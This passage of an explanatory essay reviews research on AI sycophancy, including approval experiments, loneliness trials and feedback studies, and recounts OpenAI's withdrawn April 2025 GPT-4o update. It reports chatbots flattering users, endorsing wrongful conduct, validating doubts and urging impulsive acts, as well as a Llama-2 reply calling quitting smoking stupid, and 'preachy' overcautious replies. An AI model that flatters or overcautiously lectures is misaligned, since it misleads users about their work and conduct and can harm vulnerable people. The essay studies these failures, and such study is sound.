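These signs are a proposal, not a clinical test, and the evidence for them is uneven. Experiments are relevant to the first two, and a questionnaire used in one large trial covers part of the fourth. The third rests mostly on common sense.

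### Approval makes people surer that they are right

The best-known evidence on the first sign concerns quarrels, not stories. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, an article in *Science*, began by measuring how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do:

endorsement rate = affirming replies / (affirming replies + disapproving replies)

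Human advisers' approval rate on 3,027 requests for advice was 39%, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The models cleared the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, although the forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. The models' approval rate was 47% on 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

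Cheng and colleagues summarise this by saying that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. The 49 is probably a difference in percentage points, since it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47. A rate 48% above 39% would be about 58%, while a rate 48 points above it would be 87%.

The formula also excludes replies that took no explicit side. The typical model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice (29%). The article's 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reports that other ways of counting gave the same pattern. It also reports that the tests ran between March and August 2025, so the results don't cover the newest models.

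In a letter to *Science*, quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned whether people are really so much less approving than chatbots. Meng pointed out that highly rated comments and expert replies may not resemble everyday life, in which humans flatter each other too. Cheng's team replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that they had chosen judges with no stake in the dispute because people often treat AI as a neutral outsider. A different baseline, judgements by paid online workers, supported the same conclusion. The team left open how close friends would compare. Given the research on well-meant lies described earlier, any friends the writer had nearby might flatter him nearly as much.

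Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how a chatbot's approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read one chatbot reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table uses seven-point scales to compare people whose chatbot approved of their behaviour with people whose chatbot disapproved.

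| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Eight-round chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Most of these outcomes are people's own ratings of what they felt or would do, but participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Writing to an imaginary flatmate is easier than apologising to a real one, but it is closer to actual behaviour than a rating is.

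In the first experiment, the researchers separated approval from tone by having GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the voice of a close friend without changing its content. People then read approval or disapproval in either a warm or a machine-like style. Style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. If the same holds for fiction, a curt "It's ready. Send it." would mislead the writer as much as long, enthusiastic praise.

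Thinking that a human had written the reply made no detectable difference to those judgements either, although people trusted the supposed human more. Approval had a stronger effect on participants who thought their adviser was objective. According to the preprint, people mentioned objectivity about as often after an approving reply as after a disapproving one, so approval could pass for an objective opinion, as it did in the political experiments described earlier.

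The difference between the groups could have come from approval, disapproval, or both. According to the preprint, one version of the chatbot in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to do the reverse. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous disputes, so the second version may have condemned some people unfairly and made them lose confidence they were entitled to. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies for approval. The experiments establish that a chatbot's verdict can shift a person's judgement of their own conduct in one sitting, but not how far approval alone shifts it.

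The word "dependence" in the title also overstates what the experiments measured. Participants trusted the approving chatbot more, and in the live chats they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. That doesn't by itself show dependence, since people also go back to a good accountant. Nor does approval always lead to worse decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a mildly flattering chatbot moderated people's choices by telling them things they hadn't considered.

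### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* addresses both gaps. Its authors, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one, and they followed people for three weeks. (The same research included the test in which most people chose the agreeing version.)

They began with three short studies and reported the results as d, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, and 0.8 large.

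- In the first, 228 people described a personal problem and rated what they would want from a conversation about it. They wanted more understanding and care (d = 0.77) and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) from someone close to them than from an AI. For practical information there was no detectable difference.
- In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots. The agreeing one scored higher for understanding and care (0.54) and for recognition (0.73), but not for information. It was supplying what people had said they looked for in friends.
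- In the third, 592 people talked to a chatbot and then imagined taking the same problem to a friend, relative or partner. After the agreeing chatbot, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18), and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about it enough (0.26).

The third result resembles an early stage of the second sign. After an hour with a chatbot that "gets" his story, the writer may see less point in explaining it to his sister. But the result only covers what people expected from a conversation, and nobody checked how the conversation went.

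The three-week trial had 1,364 participants, chosen to match the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to an agreeing, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot at all. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who used the agreeing chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. The agreeing chatbot's users also preferred advice from friends and family over advice from the chatbot by 0.37 points less than the neutral group did. The difference between how well they felt understood by people and by the chatbot was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

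That narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. On this reading, friends seemed less satisfying because the chatbot had come close to matching them. People in the agreeing group didn't feel significantly less understood by others than people in the neutral group did. The trial therefore supports the milder half of the second sign, that users find people disappointing, but gives no evidence that they avoid them.

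A gap of 0.19 points is small (d = 0.20). If one person were picked at random from each group, the person with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a small effect could matter across hundreds of millions of users. It could, but an average can't show whether the effect was small for most people or large for a few, and the second would be more alarming. Satisfaction was also one of the trial's exploratory measures, so the result needs repeating.

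The trial may exaggerate the effect because the researchers picked topics on which agreement might be unwise, while everyday conversations include plenty of harmless ones. It may also understate the effect, because the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, as many products do, and the trial lasted only three weeks, a short time in a friendship.

The trial also cannot show whether agreement lowered social satisfaction or neutral conversation raised it. Comparison with the group that had no chatbot might have settled this, but that group answered only the opening and closing surveys, and the questions about social satisfaction were in the ones between. The main article gives no separate results for that group. It reports that the agreeing chatbot's effect on emotional well-being did not differ detectably from that of the neutral or the challenging one.

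Participants whose chatbot questioned their views and argued back for three weeks felt less understood than those whose chatbot agreed, and felt less good after the conversations. But their general emotional well-being was not detectably worse. This is some reassurance for anyone who fears that pushback on personal decisions will hurt people. The result doesn't cover contempt, or criticism of a manuscript that someone has worked on for years, and a trial of the general public may miss harm to a few fragile people.

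In another experiment, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. The agreeing chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral chatbot did. The questions differed from those in the *Science* article, but the result strengthens the suspicion that some of the large effects in that article came from comparing approval with condemnation.

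In the three-week trial, the main effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI advice. The writer's loneliness may give him more reason to talk to a chatbot without making each conversation affect him more.

### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

In a joint trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues measured emotional dependence on a chatbot (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Their measure of dependence included distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, which are close to the fourth sign.

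People who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they were doing at the start. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that this surprised the researchers. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond a daily minimum. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for how she felt in the first week wouldn't account for that. Heavy use may cause loneliness, result from it, or both.

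The trial also had no comparison group of people who didn't use a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain either change.

People assigned to personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence, so someone who discusses only plot structure may still be at risk. The text version gave more empathetic and validating replies than either voice version, and was associated with slightly more dependence for the same amount of use. Validation is only one possible reason, because text and voice differ in many other ways.

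Other research finds that chatbots can relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) followed people for a week, and those who sent a companion chatbot more messages had a larger drop in loneliness. The link was only just statistically significant, and people again chose how much to write, but it runs in the opposite direction from the OpenAI and MIT result. The studies used different chatbots and lasted for different periods, and comfort that helps for a week may not help for a month. Neither study justifies telling the writer that his evening conversations must be making him lonelier.

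People also vary widely in how much they use chatbots for comfort, which averages hide. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the same two organisations ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as affection towards the chatbot or requests for support. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of these signs. Phang and colleagues also surveyed 4,076 people. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, even among the heaviest users of its voice mode, though those users were slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. The later protests at the loss of GPT-4o suggest that some people's distress was real. The survey relied on volunteers who answered a pop-up, so it can't give reliable percentages for all users.

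OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be 600,000 people at the 400 million weekly users that Phang and colleagues mention for early 2025. OpenAI defines a worrying pattern as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to the definition of emotional reliance used here.

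Small detection errors can distort such estimates because the behaviour is rare, as OpenAI warns. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million are over-attached, and that a detector finds 900 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. It would flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them by mistake. The true figure could also be higher than OpenAI's, since a detector that analyses only conversations would miss signs outside them, such as a user not answering their sister's calls.

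### Delusion and self-harm

The same OpenAI page estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures show that people in serious danger use ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT caused the danger, since people already in crisis look for someone to talk to and a chatbot is available at any hour.

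OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems did not always behave as intended in sensitive situations, and lists long conversations among the things it needed to improve. A person who returns every night for reassurance is likely to have long conversations.

Lawsuits go further and blame chatbots for deaths. One claims that Character.AI, which runs a service for talking to invented characters, is responsible for a teenager's suicide, and another concerns a teenager who used ChatGPT. These are allegations, and a legal complaint gives only one side's account. A transcript can show what a chatbot wrote, and a reply that encourages self-harm is a serious failure whatever happens next. It is much harder to establish whether the person would have lived without the chatbot's replies.

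Ibrahim and colleagues write that even one conversation with sycophantic AI has been shown, in severe cases, to make users more likely to harm themselves, but the source they cite is a newspaper article about one teenager. A single case can show that something terrible happened during heavy use of a chatbot, but to show that the chatbot raised the risk, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without one. An experiment that deliberately exposed suicidal people to flattery would be indefensible, so better evidence will probably have to come from conversation records and medical data.

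A chatbot's approval could plausibly make a crisis worse. A person who is losing touch with reality needs someone to question their beliefs, and a sycophantic chatbot may agree with them instead. Friends and relatives can raise doubts, unless the person has stopped seeing them. This is one reason to take the second sign seriously, even though the average effect in the three-week trial was small.

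OpenAI describes signs of danger as subtle and spread across conversations, but its work on detecting them focuses on self-harm and harm to others, not on reliance that develops more slowly. If the lonely writer starts to believe that his stories contain messages meant for him, or says that he wants to die, he needs a person's help immediately, and feedback on the draft can wait. If he has only stopped submitting stories, a chatbot that sees one draft at a time is unlikely to notice. His sister is more likely to.

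## Can harsh criticism hurt someone who asked for it?

Suppose the sister persuades the lonely writer that the chatbot has been flattering him. He tells it to be brutal from now on and pastes in his favourite story. It replies that the ending doesn't work and that he has wasted a year. The remark about the ending may be just what he needs. The remark about the year is crueller, and although he asked for brutality, it may still have wronged him and may not do him any good.

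People who want criticism can still do worse work after hearing it, so their wish for it is poor evidence that it will help them. Kluger and DeNisi (1998), in *Feedback Interventions*, trace the confusion to an influential 1956 review, which treated the fact that people often like receiving feedback as a sign that it improves their performance.

### When feedback makes work worse

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996) pooled 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on a task and people who didn't. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, which means that a randomly chosen person who received feedback would do better than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 61% of the time. But in more than a third of the comparisons, feedback made performance worse.

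Kluger and DeNisi found that chance couldn't explain the pattern of results, even though the experiments averaged only about 39 observations each and small experiments produce some negative results by chance. Whether the feedback was about success or failure didn't explain the pattern either, since both kinds had similar effects on average.

Their explanation is that people compare feedback with a goal and try to close any gap they notice. Attention is limited, so they work only on the gaps they are thinking about. Feedback can direct their attention to a detail of the task, the task as a whole, or themselves. People who start wondering whether they are any good have less attention left for the task, and their emotions may get in the way.

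On this account, "the family history delays the sisters" directs the novelist's attention to her pages, while "you have no ear for speech" directs it to herself, as "you're a natural" might. Feedback containing praise and feedback containing destructive criticism both improved performance less than feedback without such cues. The studies compared also differed in other ways, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, and Kluger and DeNisi call their theory preliminary.

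Feedback also helped less when a task was complex or unfamiliar. Kluger and DeNisi note the irony that feedback is least helpful to the people who probably need it most. Writing a novel is complex for anyone and unfamiliar to a beginner, so a beginner who asks for brutal feedback takes a bigger risk than a novelist on her sixth book. Feedback worked better when people also had a goal to compare it with, and employees who wanted more feedback than they were getting often lacked clear goals. Someone who keeps asking a chatbot for a harsher verdict may likewise need to decide what the story is supposed to do.

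Criticism can help a writer improve a chapter and still leave them less willing to write another. In *The effect of negative feedback on motivation*, Fong (2014) pooled 79 studies of children and adults. Negative feedback left people less interested in the task for its own sake, and less confident of their ability, than positive feedback did. The difference was much smaller when negative feedback was compared with neutral feedback or none, which suggests that much of the gap came from praise raising interest and confidence. The experimenters chose the feedback regardless of how well people had done, which separates the effect of hearing criticism from the effect of doing badly but also means that some of the criticism was undeserved.

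Negative feedback seemed less discouraging when it explained how to improve, when it judged the work against a fixed standard, and when a person delivered it face to face. A chatbot can do the first two but not the third, which counts against the idea that bad news is always easier to take from a machine.

Criticism can also hurt without being hostile. Stockholm University's *The potentially harmful effects of negative feedback* describes a review of research on students in which 11 studies mentioned threats to students' view of themselves. One student said the comments on their writing weren't "that negative", but found nothing positive in them and wondered, "Maybe it's just I'm rubbish". Evidently, a long list of faults can also direct a person's attention to themselves, even when it is accurate and politely worded.

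### Criticism with high expectations

If criticism hurts people by raising doubts about them, a critic might prevent some of the harm by answering those doubts. Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) tested this in *The mentor's dilemma* with Black and White American undergraduates, who wrote an essay and received detailed, largely negative comments from a White reviewer. One group received only the comments. A second also received general praise for their enthusiasm and style. A third received the comments and read that the reviewer was applying high standards and believed they could meet them.

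When the critical comments came alone, Black students were more likely than White students to suspect the reviewer of bias, and they reported the lowest motivation. Adding praise helped little. The difference in suspicion disappeared when the reviewer also mentioned high standards and assured students that they could meet them. In a second experiment, Black students' motivation still lagged when the reviewer mentioned high standards without that assurance.

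In the situation Cohen and colleagues studied, a Black student has reason to wonder whether a White reviewer's criticism reflects the essay or a stereotype. The added message offers a more encouraging explanation. The praise didn't address that doubt, although people often use a compliment to soften the criticism that follows.

These experiments measured what students said they felt. Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014), in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, tested what pupils did. Their first experiment involved 44 pupils aged 12 and 13 at an American school and went as follows:

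1. Pupils wrote an essay about a personal hero. Their teachers, all White, added suggestions and some encouragement, and corrected an average of eight errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar per essay.
2. The researchers attached one of two notes at random, which the teacher had handwritten earlier. One explained that the teacher had "very high expectations" and knew the pupil could reach them. The other said the comments were there "so that you'll have feedback on your paper".
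3. The essays went back in folders that hid the notes from the teachers, and pupils had about a week to hand in a revision if they wanted to.

The counts below follow from the percentages that Yeager and colleagues report.

| Pupils who revised their essay | Ordinary note | High-expectations note |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 3 of 11 (27%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| White | 7 of 11 (64%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

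Changing the reason given in a one-sentence note more than doubled the share of African American pupils who revised, but this was a difference of four children. The difference was barely statistically significant after adjustments that widened it to 17% versus 71%. The smaller rise among White pupils could be chance. The experiment can't show that the note worked better for one group, because the statistical test for that found no difference.

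The benefit seemed concentrated among African American pupils who had long distrusted the school. Yeager and colleagues treat that result as tentative because it rests on so few pupils. In their second experiment, the note improved the quality of final drafts. In a third, at a high school in a low-income area, they taught students to see criticism as a sign of their teachers' high standards and belief in them, which raised African American students' grades. Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2017) reported further benefits from such a note in a follow-up, but several of the same researchers ran it, so it isn't an independent check.

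A separate team, Troy, Moua and Van Boekel (2024), tested the method at a university in *Wise feedback and trust in higher education*. They randomly gave 94 undergraduates either a high-expectations message or a control message, and did not reproduce the earlier findings. A study of that size could miss a modest effect, and undergraduates may trust their teachers more than 12-year-olds do. Still, the result is a reason not to assume the note works on everyone. In their wider findings, Troy and colleagues stressed the importance of a strong relationship between student and teacher.

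A chatbot would find it especially hard to make the assurance believable. Yeager and colleagues included only pupils with average grades of B or C, because they feared that a pupil with a D or an F would find the note insincere. The teachers had months of evidence about what each pupil could do. A chatbot that has read one chapter knows little about what its author could write next year, so "I know you can do this" would be a guess. People who already distrust its praise might hear it as more flattery.

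### Unwanted advice and insults on request

A survey of conference reviewers gives some idea of how people respond to criticism they didn't ask for. In 2025, the machine-learning conference ICLR used an AI tool to comment on reviewers' reports after they had submitted them. The tool privately emailed reviewers suggestions where a report was vague, seemed to misunderstand the paper or had an unprofessional tone. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of these reviewers in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*

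Forty of the reviewers (78%) said they had meant to revise their report, but only 29 (57%) did. Most of those who didn't said the suggestions were unhelpful or unnecessary, and one cited laziness. On a seven-point scale, reviewers rated the feedback slightly above the midpoint for relevance (4.51) and slightly below it for constructiveness (3.88). These volunteers were probably keener than most, since reviewers revised only about a quarter of the more than 20,000 reviews in a trial by the conference's own team.

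More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. Pride could explain this, but their reports may also have been better and needed fewer changes. The result seems to conflict with the finding that experts seek out criticism, unless experts mainly want criticism that they have chosen and that tells them something new. The suggestions were mild, so Chen and colleagues didn't study harshness, and they didn't measure whether anyone felt hurt. Their survey suggests, though, that people easily dismiss criticism they never wanted. Someone who has asked for a verdict may take it more seriously, and so could gain more if it is right and lose more if it is wrong.

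For *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) built deliberately hostile chatbots. One, called Debbie Downer, harshly criticised any idea its user gave it. One of the three researchers found that it improved their brainstorming and kept using it regularly. Another described a personal difficulty to a hostile chatbot, which asked why they were wasting time on it. That researcher put the phone down and did something else. Ordinary GPT-4 had replied with sympathy and a list of suggestions, which kept them engaged without easing their distress.

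During the trials, Llama-2, an older model from Meta, told one of the researchers that "quitting smoking is a stupid idea" and that they probably weren't serious about it. The claim about quitting is false as well as rude, and it would give anyone who believed it a reason to keep smoking.

These three people had designed the hostility, knew its purpose and could stop it whenever they liked. Their experiences can show that some people find a rude chatbot useful, but not how often, or how it affects someone who is already feeling low. The three-week trial described earlier is somewhat reassuring about chatbots that argue back, but it didn't test contemptuous ones.

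### The argument from consent

Without stronger evidence of harm, why shouldn't a chatbot simply do as it is told? The case for compliance can be set out in four steps:

1. Adults may choose what kind of feedback they receive.
2. Someone who asks for harsh feedback knows what they are asking for.
3. If the feedback hurts, the person it hurts is the one who chose it.
4. So the assistant should comply.

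Cai and colleagues are sympathetic to this reasoning. They call today's chatbots paternalistic for treating what is good for some people as good for everyone, and argue that users should bear some of the responsibility. But they also say that users must opt in, the moment must be suitable, and a story or a stated reason should frame the hostility. Some teams in their 17-person design workshop wanted the AI to gauge a person's mood first.

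The argument for giving people the harsh criticism they ask for is strongest for a professional with a deadline. A novelist who is sending a chapter to an agent on Friday, and has already been through five rounds of editors and reviewers, knows what a cold tone feels like. She can choose it for herself, since she is the one it may hurt. A chatbot that opens with a paragraph about her feelings is wasting her time.

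Even she has agreed only to honesty in an unpleasant tone, not to invented faults. A chatbot that has learned that a user hates reassurance may find flaws in sound work, as Liang and colleagues' experiment with saved notes showed. Most people who type "be brutal" have probably never heard of this problem, so the second premise is weaker than it looks, even for confident adults.

The first premise is about adults, so it doesn't cover a 14-year-old who asks for harsh criticism of her songs. Her age weakens her claim to be insulted on request, but she is still owed the truth. The pupils in Yeager and colleagues' experiment were younger than she is, and their teachers still pointed out errors and asked for more evidence. A chatbot that told her a weak chorus was wonderful would be treating her worse than a decent teacher would. It also often can't tell that she is 14, which is a practical reason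 to make its ordinary candour fit for a teenager.

An adult in crisis may have every right to choose blunt feedback, yet be unable to judge how it will affect him. A man who hasn't slept for three days and has pinned all his hopes on a manuscript might hear "this isn't ready" as a judgment on his life. The case for bluntness is also weaker here because his family would share the consequences. Without lying, an assistant could tell him that the manuscript can wait and ask how he is. If he recovers and asks again in a month, he is entitled to a candid assessment of the manuscript.

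Requests for harsh criticism are harder to handle when they come from self-contempt. Someone who shares a draft and writes "I already know I'm no good, I just need someone to say it" may know exactly what he wants and, if self-verification theory is right, may find agreement reassuring. But he has chosen the verdict in advance, so a chatbot that repeats it is being sycophantic, however harsh it sounds and whatever the quality of the draft. He can choose the tone of the reply, but his consent doesn't make a false statement true. If the draft is weak, the assistant should say so, but one draft can't show that its author is no good.

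Consent can also become outdated. The novelist might save "be brutal" as a standing instruction in March, forget about it, and in November paste in a poem for her father's funeral. Few people would say she had chosen a savage review of that poem, even though she once asked for brutal feedback.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the assistant may be harsh. The conclusion that it *should* be needs a further reason. A human editor can decline a client's invitation to be insulting without wronging the client. A defender of the argument can answer that the editor has scruples to protect, while a chatbot is a tool, and a company that makes it refuse is imposing its own taste on someone else's business. That is a good defense of a harsh tone but a weaker one of contempt, because the company knows that some of the people who ask for harshness are minors or unwell, and that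 it can't reliably identify them.

### The cost of holding back

Withholding criticism can also hurt people. A founder may lose his savings if no one tells him his plan breaks the law, and a memoirist may spend four more years on a book whose central problem was visible in the first chapter. These losses are easy to overlook because people rarely complain about a warning they never received.

A rough calculation helps to compare the two risks. Let p be the chance that the person asking is fragile, h the net harm the verdict would do to a fragile person, and c what a sturdier person would lose by not hearing it. Withholding the verdict does less harm on average only if

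p × h > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (c + h)

If the verdict would harm a fragile person as much as silence would harm a sturdy one (h = c), the assistant should stay silent only when the person is more likely than not to be fragile. If h is 20 times c, it should stay silent when the chance of fragility is above about 5%. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, and an assistant has other options, such as asking a question first. But under this formula, the mere possibility that a user is fragile isn't enough to justify hiding a verdict. When a lot of money or time is at stake, c is large.

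An insult such as "You've wasted a year," by contrast, tells the lonely writer nothing about how to fix his ending, so he loses almost nothing if the chatbot leaves it out. With c close to zero, even a small chance of harm is enough reason to omit it. Kluger and DeNisi's finding that destructive criticism weakens feedback also supports omitting insults. But as Cai and colleagues' trials illustrate, c isn't always zero, because some people find hostility funny or bracing. Someone who asks for a comic roast of a limerick has made the insults part of a game, and it would be priggish for a chatbot to refuse.

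Assuming that someone is too fragile for criticism is also condescending, and the person may notice. Yeager and colleagues cite research in which teachers overpraised mediocre work, especially by pupils from racial minorities, to raise the pupils' self-esteem or to show that they weren't prejudiced. Pupils who sense this can take the praise as a sign that the teacher expects little of them. A chatbot that went easy on writers with imperfect English, or on anyone who mentioned having been depressed, would repeat the teachers' mistake, and writers who couldn't tell it was doing so would have no chance to object.

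An assistant can therefore decline to insult someone without refusing to be candid. It can tell the lonely writer, as coldly as he likes, that his ending fails because nothing earlier in the story prepares for it. The line between candour and insult is less clear when the true verdict is itself devastating. "This book can't be saved, so write a different one" may sound as cruel as "find another hobby", but it is about the book, and for some manuscripts it is the most useful advice an editor could give. A chatbot with good grounds for that conclusion should tell the writer and explain those grounds so that he can check them.

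## What have AI companies changed, and how did users respond?

Whether a chatbot will tell a writer that a book can't be saved depends partly on how the company trained it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so agreeable that the company withdrew it within days. Less than four months later, OpenAI removed the underlying model, GPT-4o, and paying customers demanded it back.

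### How an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned only "subtle changes to the way it responds", which were meant to guide conversations towards productive outcomes. A Reddit user then asked ChatGPT about a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". The software developer Simon Willison quotes the reply, in which ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and praised the user's "incredible instinct" for absurdity.

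According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. For example, it might have agreed with a writer who thought her chapter was hopeless.

On Sunday night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt as a stopgap. The new version included the line "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." On Monday 28 April the company began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day.

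In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's replies using several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, although each had looked beneficial on its own.

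A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the new signals have a combined weight of w, and the main signal has the rest, the candid reply's lead is

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w

Adding either new signal alone, with a weight of 0.2, leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.4 points. Adding both raises w to 0.4, and the flattering reply then scores 0.2 points higher. Testing the two changes separately would not have revealed this reversal.

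OpenAI also failed to catch the problem in its tests before the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the experts' doubts, and now says that was the wrong decision.

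OpenAI had relied on users' preferences before. In August 2024 it announced a GPT-4o update that users "tend to prefer", but said it couldn't yet explain exactly how the new replies differed. In its first account of the April failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over bad behaviour even when users liked the new version.

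### A former executive's account

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, attributes ChatGPT's flattery to how people reacted to the profiles it made of them. In posts on X reported by the technology news site The Decoder, he wrote that ChatGPT's memory feature was originally meant to let users see and edit these profiles. People reacted badly to remarks such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the profiles had to be hidden. He said this was the reason for what he called "the extreme sycophancy RLHF". He had argued with his team about it until they showed him his own profile, which upset him too.

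This is one man's recollection, and he worked at Microsoft, not OpenAI. OpenAI's explanation of the April update doesn't mention the profiles. Both accounts could be true, since a model that already flattered people could have started flattering them more in April.

Even if Parakhin is right about what happened, the reaction he describes is poor evidence that people can't take criticism of their work, because "has narcissistic tendencies" is a judgement of the person that nobody had asked for. The novelist who asks whether her opening is too slow has asked for a judgement of four pages of her writing.

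Parakhin also wrote that a model trained to flatter stays that way, and that keeping a separate, franker model would be "too expensive". If he meant that only retraining can help, the first claim is too strong, because Naveed and Fain's objective instructions removed a good part of one model's bias towards its user's work. Instructions are also much cheaper than a second model, and OpenAI has since used them to adjust ChatGPT's default personality.

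### GPT-5 and the demand for the old model

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the removal within 24 hours because of "overwhelming" requests from paying customers, but OpenAI (2026) describes these customers as a subset of its subscribers. Some wanted more time to move work, such as developing creative ideas, to the new model, and some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

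Those subscribers wanted a model that was friendlier than GPT-5 but less sycophantic than GPT-4o after the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. This fits the experiments in which people liked an agreeable chatbot but gained nothing from extra flattery. It is unclear from the subscribers' requests how much they valued the friendly wording and how much the favourable verdicts, and they may not have known themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o's style as people-pleasing, which covers both.

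OpenAI responded partly by letting people choose ChatGPT's style. Fortune (2025) lists four optional personalities released with GPT-5, including a sarcastic "cynic". More followed, and Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* presented the December controls as good news for anyone who found ChatGPT "rude or sassy". OpenAI also kept adjusting the default style.

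| Date | Change to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 arrives with the cynic, robot, listener and nerd personalities |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 adds Professional, Candid and Quirky |
| 19 December 2025 | Users can turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down |
| 22 January 2026 | The default personality becomes more conversational |
| 10 February 2026 | Replies become "more measured and grounded in tone" |
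| 3 March 2026 | Replies contain fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends |
| 16 March 2026 | Replies contain fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |

Users seem to have complained about more than coldness, since in January 2026 OpenAI also promised to fix "overly cautious or preachy responses". A chatbot can irritate people by lecturing as well as by flattering, and neither gives the novelist a useful opinion of her chapter. OpenAI describes the 2026 changes in terms of style, relevance and quality, and gives no figures for sycophancy, so readers can't tell from its notes whether the chatbot's feedback became more or less honest.

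OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate demand. OpenAI had restored the model for paying subscribers, so if the 0.1% is a share of all users, the total includes many people who couldn't have chosen it. Even 0.1% would be 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

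### Does a personality setting change the verdict?

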